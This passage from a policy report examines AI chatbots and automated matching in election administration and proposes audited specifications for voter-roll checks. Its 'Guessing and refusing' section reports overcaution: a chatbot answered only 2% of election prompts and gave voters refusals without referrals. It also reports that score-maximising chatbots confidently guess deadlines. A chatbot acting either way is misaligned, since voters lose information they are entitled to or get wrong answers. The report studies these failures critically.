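Everything above is about general chatbots, which companies built to answer every kind of question. An election office that runs its own tool can limit the subject, choose the sources and correct an error the same day. It also becomes responsible for the tool's answers to voters.

Marion County, Indiana, planned one such tool for its voter registration office. *AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) describes a web chat that would draw on the office's written procedures and voter materials, and that call-centre staff could use too. The pilot was due to run from 7 April to 5 May, the day of Indiana's primary. Those weeks would provide plenty of real questions, but a misled voter would have little time to correct the mistake.

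Chatfield planned to measure the accuracy of the answers, ask staff and voters for feedback, and compare the number of phone calls with earlier elections. Accuracy is the right thing to measure, but the number of calls is a poor proxy for good service, because a person who receives a confident wrong answer doesn't call either. Turnout also affects the number of calls, so calls could fall in a low-turnout primary even if the chatbot didn't help. The February report came before the pilot, so it contains no results.

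Other public bodies have tested similar tools outside elections. Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the government's own web pages. After its first pilot, the service reported in 2024 that most users found the tool useful but its answers were not accurate enough for a government website. Some answers contained invented information even though the source pages were official.

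New York City released a chatbot to the public in 2023 to help business owners follow local rules, with worse results. Reporters at The Markup found in 2024 that its answers wrongly described it as legal for employers to take a share of workers' tips and for landlords to turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. People often check a doubtful answer on an official website, so when the error is on that website, they lose their usual way of catching it.

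### Mistaken notices

In October 2022, Colorado's secretary of state mailed postcards to tens of thousands of noncitizens inviting them to register to vote. The office had used driver's licence records and other data to try to reach eligible people who were not on the voter list. Colorado issues some licences to noncitizens, and the office did not filter those people out because information was missing from the licence file.

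The postcard correctly stated that only citizens could register, so proofreading it would not have revealed the error, which was in the mailing list. As in Texas, checking a small random sample of names could have revealed it. Receiving a postcard did not register anyone, but as in Oregon, a noncitizen who takes an official invitation as permission to register may face serious legal trouble.

According to the Election Assistance Commission, some offices already have AI draft notice templates with blank date fields. Staff then fill in the dates so that the software can't generate a false one. This works because an office can check a notice once and send it to thousands of people, which it can't do with a chatbot's replies.

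### Guessing and refusing

A developer who rewards a chatbot only for correct answers encourages it to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and a referral to the election office both earn nothing. If the chatbot has a 30% chance of being right about a deadline, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and referring the voter earns none, so a chatbot trained to maximise its score will always guess.

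Rewarding user satisfaction doesn't solve this, because a voter who asks for a deadline usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that participants in an experiment with 2,474 voters rated an AI voter guide as accurate and trustworthy. The guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and may well have deserved these ratings, but the ratings measure trust rather than errors. Raters may also reward detail, and in the 2024 test by Angwin and colleagues, inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones and often seemed plausible at first glance.

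An objective that penalises every error but ignores refusals leads to the opposite failure, excessive refusal. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of chatbots in several languages, found that Gemini answered only 2% of election prompts. ChatGPT answered most of them, but wrongly claimed that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. The audit favours strict limits to protect against propaganda and false information. But a refusal with no link or phone number does not help a voter who needs a registration deadline.

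A chatbot that refuses to answer also sends people to other sources, which may be no better. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used ordinary search engines. The study didn't cover polling hours, so it doesn't show that chatbots are safe for deadlines, but it is a good reason to compare chatbots' errors with those of the sources people would otherwise use.

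### The cost of a referral

A referral takes most voters a few minutes, but some never follow it up. In an invented example, a lost vote counts as 100 units of harm, and half of the people who receive a misleading answer lose their vote, so a misleading answer causes 50 units of harm on average. A referral causes 0.5 units of harm in time and trouble, plus 2 units because 2% of the people referred give up and don't vote. The total is 2.5 units, so the chatbot should answer only if the chance of misleading the voter is below 5%.

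| Chance of a misleading answer | Expected cost of answering | Cost if 2% give up after a referral | Cost if 10% give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 5.9% | 2.95 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

At the 5.9% rate Gardner found, referring everyone is slightly better if 2% of them give up and much worse if 10% do. An office therefore needs to know what happens after a referral. A link that opens the right page in the voter's language will lose fewer people than the phone number of an office that has closed for the day.

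The 5% limit also shows how to correct the scoring. If a correct answer earns one point and a referral earns none, a wrong answer must lose 19 points. Answering at 95% confidence then has an expected score of zero, the same as a referral, and at any lower confidence referring the voter scores better. This still requires the system's confidence to be accurate, a weakness shared by the scores for removing voters.

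Answers to questions about polling places show that chatbots can already make good referrals. GPT-4 did best on these questions in 2024 because it declined to list addresses and linked to official resources, while Gemini produced long lists of outdated addresses. In States United's early 2026 test, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers about polling places but in only 34% of its other answers. According to States United, a chatbot has to send voters to the official lookup tool because it can't know their addresses and match them to a precinct map. When asked about a deadline, it can produce a plausible date without looking anything up.

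### Answers from approved and dated text

In a stricter design, the language model matches the voter's question to an approved answer instead of writing its own. The election office writes an answer to each common question and stores it with the place and election it covers, its legal source, the date someone last checked it and the date it expires. The voter sees the office's own words, the source and the date. If no current answer fits, or the voter's county is unclear, the system asks a follow-up question or gives the office's contact details.

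Such a system can't invent a deadline, but it can choose the wrong answer, for instance by giving a first-time voter the rules for someone who has moved. Staff may also be slow to update the text after a court ruling. An expiry date on each answer limits this problem, because the system makes a referral instead of giving an answer that nobody has renewed. Showing the official wording also preserves exceptions that a summary might drop, such as Utah's signature check, if the office included them.

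The Wahl-O-Mat, a related German tool run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, has used fixed text for more than 20 years. It lets voters compare their views with the parties' positions on a set list of statements, 38 of them for the 2025 election, and can't answer questions outside that list. Wahl.Chat, launched for the same election, accepts any question. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) quotes Wahl.Chat's promise to give neutral answers based on the parties' programmes, but notes that it also brings in live web material through the search service Perplexity. An election office that used live web material would lose control over which text its answers came from.

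Searching for sources helps. In the June test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. But citing more official pages did not make a model more accurate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored within a few points of each other, although government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's.

Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) argues that models make up answers where official information is missing, and that they should use data collected from state and local officials. Democracy Works has an interest in this argument because it supplies such data, but the errors on local questions support the argument. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by 20 October 2026, ChatGPT offered Democracy Works' information on registration, deadlines and voting locations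 in several languages, with links to official sources. OpenAI gives no error rate for these answers.

Schaul and Duncan reported nine days later that OpenAI's and Anthropic's data partnerships had not prevented significant errors. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. But their test was mainly about races and candidates, while the data OpenAI describes covers voting procedures, so OpenAI's partnership could have improved answers about deadlines without preventing these errors.

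Even a model with the right documents can misread them. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark that tested three models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections, found that they failed in some cases where the evidence was inconclusive. It covered political information rather than voting procedures, but election rules can also be unsettled, for instance while a court is reviewing a deadline. The approved text should then explain that the date may change and when the office will update it.

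None of these tests measures how often a tool limited to approved, dated text gives a voter the wrong deadline. An election office could measure this before opening its tool to the public. It would need to ask questions in every language it offers, including broad questions where the important rule is easy to miss, and repeat them after each change in the law. It should also ask questions that no approved text answers and count how often the tool refers the voter elsewhere instead of guessing.

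## Requirements that the evidence supports

An election office can write down most of its protections against wrongly removing voters before it chooses any software. The table lists ten requirements for maintaining voter rolls. Support for a requirement is strong where different kinds of evidence agree, such as audits, court records and experiments, and weak where it rests on reasoning or a few cases.

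| Requirement | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for the correct status of each voter, never a number of removals | Savings targets in Australia and Britain, alleged quotas at USCIS | Moderate, since most cases concern benefits |
| Publish the error cost ratio and a limit on wrongful removals | Thresholds that nobody chose openly | Strong for having a ratio, none for a particular number |
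| Let a flag open an enquiry but change nothing else | Missouri's order to bar voters before checking | Strong |
| Require independent evidence before removal | Old licence records in Texas, old Social Security records in SAVE | Strong |
| Never treat silence alone as proof | Wisconsin's unanswered postcards, Michigan's fraud findings | Strong |
| Freeze removals before elections | Voters with no time to correct a mistake | Moderate |
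| Give reviewers time, authority and no quota | West Bengal's mass notices, caseworkers misled by a chatbot | Strong that poor review fails, weaker that these conditions fix it |
| Give notice and restore people quickly | Voters who miss a single letter | Moderate |
| Audit errors by group | Higher error rates for minority voters in Wisconsin | Strong that gaps exist, weak on their causes |
| Stop the system when errors pass a set level | Thousands of wrong benefit suspensions in Britain | Weak |

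Most of these requirements are constraints, because an objective depends on estimates that may be wrong. If overconfident software gives a citizen a 99% chance of being a noncitizen, a rule that only minimises expected harm will remove that person from the voter roll. Also requiring a second record prevents this, unless that record is wrong too. But constraints sometimes block a correct removal, such as one with excellent evidence in the last week of October. An office that can't check its software's probabilities should accept this drawback.

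The stopping rule has the weakest support because few offices have tried one, but a trial in Albania suggests why it is needed. *From pilot to policy*, published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on elections, describes how Albania's election commission tested an AI vote-counting tool in 3% of polling places in 2025 while staff also counted by hand. The tool was accurate at first, but two problems arose that the commission had not foreseen. As the night went on, tired workers held ballots up too briefly, and the tool counted some of them twice. It also missed valid ballots whose markings had faded with handling.

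### A full specification for a citizenship check

Suppose a state has 2,000,000 registered voters. If SAVE flagged them at its national rate, it would flag about 830. If 22% of those flags were wrong, as in the four jurisdictions that the Bipartisan Policy Center studied, about 180 of the people flagged would be citizens and 650 would be noncitizens. An elected board could choose different values for the ratio of 20, the limit of five and the deadlines below.

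1. Objective. The system helps staff give each voter the correct status. The office scores it by the errors that audits find, counting one wrongful removal as 20 missed ineligible registrations. No contract, staff appraisal or announcement sets a target for flags or removals.
2. Threshold and limit. Staff remove a voter only if the evidence makes ineligibility more than 95.2% likely. The state makes no more than five wrongful removals in a two-year election cycle. The board publishes both numbers.
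3. Test. The office first runs 3,000 records of naturalised citizens whose papers the licence agency has seen, and 100 fabricated records that should match nobody. It does not use the system if more than ten of the citizens come back flagged, or if any fabricated person comes back as a citizen.
4. Clearing. Staff use licence records to confirm as many citizens as they can, and send only the remaining names to SAVE.
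5. Flags. A flag requires a record of noncitizenship that matches the voter's name, date of birth and one other identifier. A failure to confirm citizenship is not a flag. A flag leaves the voter's status unchanged.
6. Review. A reviewer with no daily quota examines the registration form, the licence file and the federal record. A second reviewer examines every flag that the first upholds, without seeing the first one's conclusion. The office mixes in 60 flags it knows are wrong and 60 it knows are right.
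7. Evidence. Removal requires two records from separate sources, at least one of which someone has checked in the past 60 days. If the voter became a permanent resident as a child, staff also search passport records and the parents' naturalisation records.
8. Notice. The office writes to every address it can find, in the voter's language where it can, and follows up by phone, email or text. The voter has 90 days to reply. Silence does not count as one of the two records.
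9. Audit before removal. If staff propose 500 removals, an independent team checks 196 of them, chosen at random, using sources that the reviewers did not use. If it finds a citizen or cannot settle a case, staff recheck all 500. The team checks every case in a batch of fewer than 200.
10. Doubtful cases. If the evidence falls short, the voter stays on the list as "challenged" and can vote after signing a statement of citizenship under penalty of perjury.
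11. Freeze. In the 90 days before any federal primary or general election, the office removes no one under this programme and sends no demands for proof. It starts each round in January of an odd-numbered year.
12. Restoration. A removed voter who signs the same statement is back on the list within one working day. On election day, that person's provisional ballot counts unless the office can show that the voter is ineligible.
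13. Yearly audit. Auditors compare the share of wrong flags across groups and counties, checking at least 200 flags from each group. They also count the ineligible people whom staff found by other means and the system missed.
14. Stopping. The state auditor halts the system after a sixth wrongful removal, if reviewers uphold more than three of the 60 wrong test flags, if one group's share of wrong flags is clearly more than twice another's, or if the supplier changes the data or the matching without a new test. Before restarting it, staff recheck every removal since the last clean audit.

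Several of these clauses adapt published advice. The Institute for Responsive Government proposed the test batch of known citizens and invented people, which avoids putting real noncitizens at risk. Morse and colleagues suggested the matching standard and the "challenged" status. They also report a USCIS official's estimate that about 50,000 people share a name, a date of birth and the last four Social Security digits with someone else. Even a match on all three should therefore lead only to an enquiry.

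### Where the numbers come from

The ratio and the limit require different sample sizes. With a ratio of 20, the office needs to be confident that fewer than one removal in 21 is wrong, and a random sample of 62 with no mistakes gives it 95% confidence of that. The sample has to be about three times the ratio, so a board that chose a ratio of 100 would need a sample of about 300. But finding no mistakes in 62 cases is still compatible with about 24 wrongful removals among 500. To be 95% confident that there are no more than five wrongful removals, the team has to check 196 of the 500 and find no mistakes.

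The test batch is less precise. If all 180 wrong flags in the example fell on 100,000 naturalised voters, the system would flag about five of the 3,000 test citizens. A limit of ten lets such a system pass and will usually catch one that wrongly flags three or four times as many. DHS may receive the names of people whom SAVE flags, so the office should get a written agreement that test records will not be passed on.

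An audit that compares error rates between groups needs more flags than many states will have. Auditors need about 200 flags from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 10%. A small state would have to combine results from several years or pool its results with those of other states.

Auditors can't estimate missed registrations by sampling the voter list. If one registration in 40,000 is ineligible, they would have to check an average of 40,000 voters to find one. Clause 13 therefore counts people found by other means, such as those who ticked "No" beside the citizenship statement.

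The work would take about 1,170 hours, or roughly ten weeks for four people each working 30 hours a week. First reviews take 415 hours at 30 minutes each. If reviewers uphold 600 flags, second reviews take another 300 hours. The 120 test flags take 60 hours, and the audit takes 392 hours at two hours a case. Letters and phone calls would add to the total, but clearing people with licence records first could reduce it.

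### Applying it to real cases

Anthony Nel's case is the reason for the last sentence of clause 7. Social Security and DHS files can both be out of date for someone who gained citizenship through a parent, so such a voter could be removed even under the rule requiring two records. A search of passport records should confirm that Nel is a citizen.

In Denton County, Texas, the specification would let staff remove the 14 flagged voters who had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, if a recent check of the federal record confirmed this. The 56 who never replied would stay on the list as challenged voters unless staff found a second record. If all 56 are noncitizens, their ineligible registrations would remain, but none of these people could vote without signing a false statement that would be easy to prosecute.

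### Changes for a check on movers

Most of these clauses can stay for a mover check, though its flags are usually more accurate. In Wisconsin, at most 92% of the flags were correct, which is still below the 95.2% threshold, so the waiting period in federal law remains a sensible default.

When a voter's new address is in the same state, the office should automatically update the registration rather than cancel it, and tell the voter, so that the voter stays on the list. Morse and colleagues cite a study in Orange County, California, which estimated that automatic updates raised movers' turnout by almost six percentage points.

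Confirmation notices should go to both the voter's old and new addresses. Nationally, 69.7% of these notices get no reply, partly because offices send them to homes that people have left. In 2010 Orange County gave the credit agency Experian the names of 1,000 voters with no recent activity. Experian had a newer address for more than half, and voters were far more likely to answer a notice sent to that address. The county updated 74,100 records with such data between 2012 and 2020.

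### Shorter specifications for polling places and messages

For polling places, the software should minimise the longest expected wait, with these constraints:

- No site's expected wait exceeds 30 minutes, and no step at any site, from check-in to scanning, runs above 85% of capacity in the busiest hour.
- The forecast adds an estimate of voters who left the line last time.
- A clerk divides expected arrivals by capacity at every site before approving the plan, and goes back to the fixed rule for machines per voter if the plan fails.
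- The office keeps 5% of its machines in reserve. Poll workers count the line every hour, and a 20-minute wait brings a spare machine.

The arithmetic behind the capacity limit is well established, but the evidence for gains from optimisation comes mostly from simulations with estimated inputs. International IDEA reports that electoral authorities are still cautious about using AI to allocate resources among polling sites. More automation is reasonable here than in list maintenance, because anyone can see a long line and officials can shorten it the same day.

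For official messages, the objective is a correct answer or a useful referral:

- The chatbot chooses from approved text with an expiry date, and a wrong answer costs 19 times as much as a correct one earns.
- Before launch, staff ask 300 varied questions in each language. If none of the answers is misleading, the office can be 95% confident that the rate for similar questions is below 1%.
- Staff withdraw an answer as soon as they learn that it contains a wrong date, place or requirement, and shut the whole tool down if it happens again within a week.
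- Before a mass mailing, staff check 100 random recipients against a source that did not supply the list. If 3% of the names are wrong, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024) recommends an appeals process for voters misled by an official chatbot, so that someone sent to the wrong polling place can explain what happened and have their vote counted. The election office would have to keep a record of the chatbot's answers, and state law would have to let officials accept the ballot.

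Support for these message rules is moderate, because none of the chatbot tests measured a tool limited to approved text.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on a list of "high-risk" systems that includes some election software but probably not voter-list tools. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the list's entry on elections applies only if a system is meant to influence how or whether people vote and people are directly exposed to its output, so software that affects turnout by accident doesn't qualify. The examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* put ballot counting and neutral chatbots run by election authorities outside the entry, and don't mention voter lists.

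In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy asks the Commission to state that tools for maintaining or verifying lists of eligible voters are out of scope. It argues that these tools have an administrative function, though it accepts that errors "could indirectly affect participation."

This is a fair reading of the law, but it leaves voters with less protection than travellers. The Commission's draft treats software that flags a named traveller for extra border checks as high-risk, even if a person makes the final assessment. It also treats software that evaluates people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. A tool that flags a named voter does much the same job, but it is not classed as high-risk because the entry on elections requires an intention to influence. The list-maintenance failures in Texas and Wisconsin did not require one.

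The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that an amendment moved the main duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If voter-list tools are not on the list of high-risk systems, the delay does not affect them. If the Commission includes them in its final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, the duties would still not apply to elections before 2 December 2027. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether these tools are high-risk.

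Even a broader list might not cover a fixed matching rule. The Commission doesn't count a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring as an AI system, and the same reasoning would exempt a rule like Crosscheck's. The specification above therefore applies to any automated flag, whatever technique produces it.

### American and international guidance

Federal guidance in the United States comes closer to the specification, but it doesn't bind state or county election offices. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's civil rights, among other things. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's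 chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which could exempt much record matching.

State laws on AI and elections mostly deal with fake images and recordings in campaigns. Some general laws also apply to election offices, such as a Texas requirement that public agencies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That requirement helps voters who use a chatbot, but not voters flagged by software they never deal with. In the McCourt School of Public Policy interview, Merivaki calls policies on AI in election administration sparse, and Ziogas asks for rules on what offices may do, what they must disclose and what is off-limits. He also wants independent experts to test the tools and people to keep final authority. The specification includes all of this and adds numerical requirements, because an auditor can't tell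 whether a tool has failed without them.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out standards for voter lists in its 2002 *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters*, and in 2024 it adopted a declaration on how the code applies to digital technologies and AI. Under the code, authorities should publish the lists, update them at least once a year and let missing voters register through a process that courts can review. Published lists helped volunteers catch errors in Ohio. The code also advises against letting polling-station staff decide on election day to add a voter, which conflicts with election-day registration in many American states. The provisional ballot in clause 12 avoids most of that conflict, because officials decide afterwards.

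In its June 2026 report, UNDP calls for political and social consensus on AI in elections, especially where it affects rights or acts with a high degree of autonomy. At the report's launch, the UN's head of political affairs, Rosemary DiCarlo, said that human oversight must remain essential and that the report was "not an endorsement of AI for every context" (*USG DiCarlo calls for responsible use of AI to strengthen trust*, 2026). UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Electoral Administration* (2026) describes a training course in Jordan where election staff learned to start from the problem, ask whether AI suits it, and settle who is accountable before adopting anything. This is good advice on how to reach a decision, but it leaves the thresholds to each authority, so two offices could both follow it and treat a flagged voter very differently.

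### No AI in eligibility decisions

Merivaki argues against replacing existing list maintenance with AI models that look for noncitizens or dead voters, because doing so can harm voters and undermine trust. Ben Green's objection to human oversight also supports keeping AI out, since a promise of review can make a risky tool look safe. International IDEA reports that Australia's electoral commission runs core election work strictly by "analog methods", while exploring AI for communications and internal tasks.

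The drawback is that more ineligible registrations stay on the list. In the example state, the 650 noncitizens would remain unless staff found them some other way. Staff would find some by reading every registration form, but at one minute each, two million forms would take more than 33,000 hours.

A ban on AI might also be too narrow or too broad. Banning only systems that learn from data would still permit the fixed rules behind Florida's felon list and Crosscheck, while a ban on all automated matching would conflict with the federal requirement to check new applications against licence and Social Security records. Neither ban would prevent the mistakes people make without software, such as those Oregon's clerks made with foreign passports.

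### AI as a first screen only

Supporters of using software as a first screen want it to narrow the search and people to make the decisions. Friedman and Orey reached this view after studying SAVE's results. A year earlier, Morse and colleagues had more cautiously advised officials to use SAVE only to confirm eligibility, never to disqualify anyone, until researchers had tested it thoroughly. Under either approach, an office can clear most voters without asking them for documents.

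The best reason for a screen is that careful review takes a reasonable amount of time, which in the example is a little over two hours for each noncitizen removed. The main weakness is that reviewers may come to approve whatever the software flags, so the specification requires testing them with known cases. A screen also leaves some ineligible people registered when staff can't find a second record.

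### Wider automation with faster removal

The third position starts from the drawbacks of waiting to remove names from the rolls. Morse and colleagues note that Michigan had 8.2 million registered voters in 2022 but only 7.6 million residents old enough to vote, because about 11% of registrations were in the federal waiting period before removal. They call claims of fraud based on such numbers largely unfounded, but accept that long lists encourage false stories, lead to lawsuits and can erode trust. Small offices also have little staff time to spend on each name.

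Database checks have worked elsewhere. A 2009 law let states check the citizenship of applicants for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, against Social Security data. Within a year, states reported match rates of 93–99%, and one expected to save up to $26 million a year, according to the Institute for Responsive Government. But, as in Utah, a database's success at confirming citizens does not justify removing voters it fails to match.

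Faster removal also needs a safeguard for mistakes. Morse and colleagues discuss letting states that offer same-day registration cancel a suspected mover's registration immediately, but they warn that a wrongly removed voter may arrive without the documents needed to register again. Virginia shows the risk of removing voters quickly without such a safeguard. People flagged as noncitizens there have 14 days to affirm their citizenship. Nadra Wilson, who was born in Brooklyn, received her letter after the deadline because it went to an old address.

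### What the choice costs

The next table compares the three positions in the example state. It assumes that staff find a second record for 500 of the 650 noncitizens, that citizens fail to reply at the 61% rate found in Wisconsin, and that under the third position the office removes everyone who doesn't reply.

| Position | Staff hours on flags | Flagged noncitizens still registered | Citizens removed |
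|---|---|---|---|
| No automated flags | 0 | 650 | 0 |
| First screen, as specified | About 1,170 | 150 | Up to 5 |
| Removal unless the voter proves citizenship | About 35, to check replies | 0 | About 110 |

Someone who thinks a wrongful removal and a missed ineligible registration are equally bad should prefer fast removal, which makes 110 errors, against 155 for the screen and 650 for leaving flags alone. The screen is better than fast removal if a wrongful removal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a missed ineligible registration. If it is more than about six times as bad, even leaving flags alone is better than fast removal. Leaving flags alone is better than the screen only if a wrongful removal is more than 100 times as bad, or if the office can't spare the staff for the screen.

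These results depend on the invented inputs, especially the reply rate. If only 10% of citizens failed to reply, fast removal would cancel the registrations of 18 citizens, and the screen would do better only above a ratio of about 12. Supporters of faster removal therefore have good reason to pay for better notices first, and to measure how many eligible voters answer them.

More automation is reasonable for movers, because flags on them are more often right and far too numerous to review by hand. An office could automate in-state address updates and act quickly when a voter confirms a move, while still waiting when its only evidence is an unanswered card.
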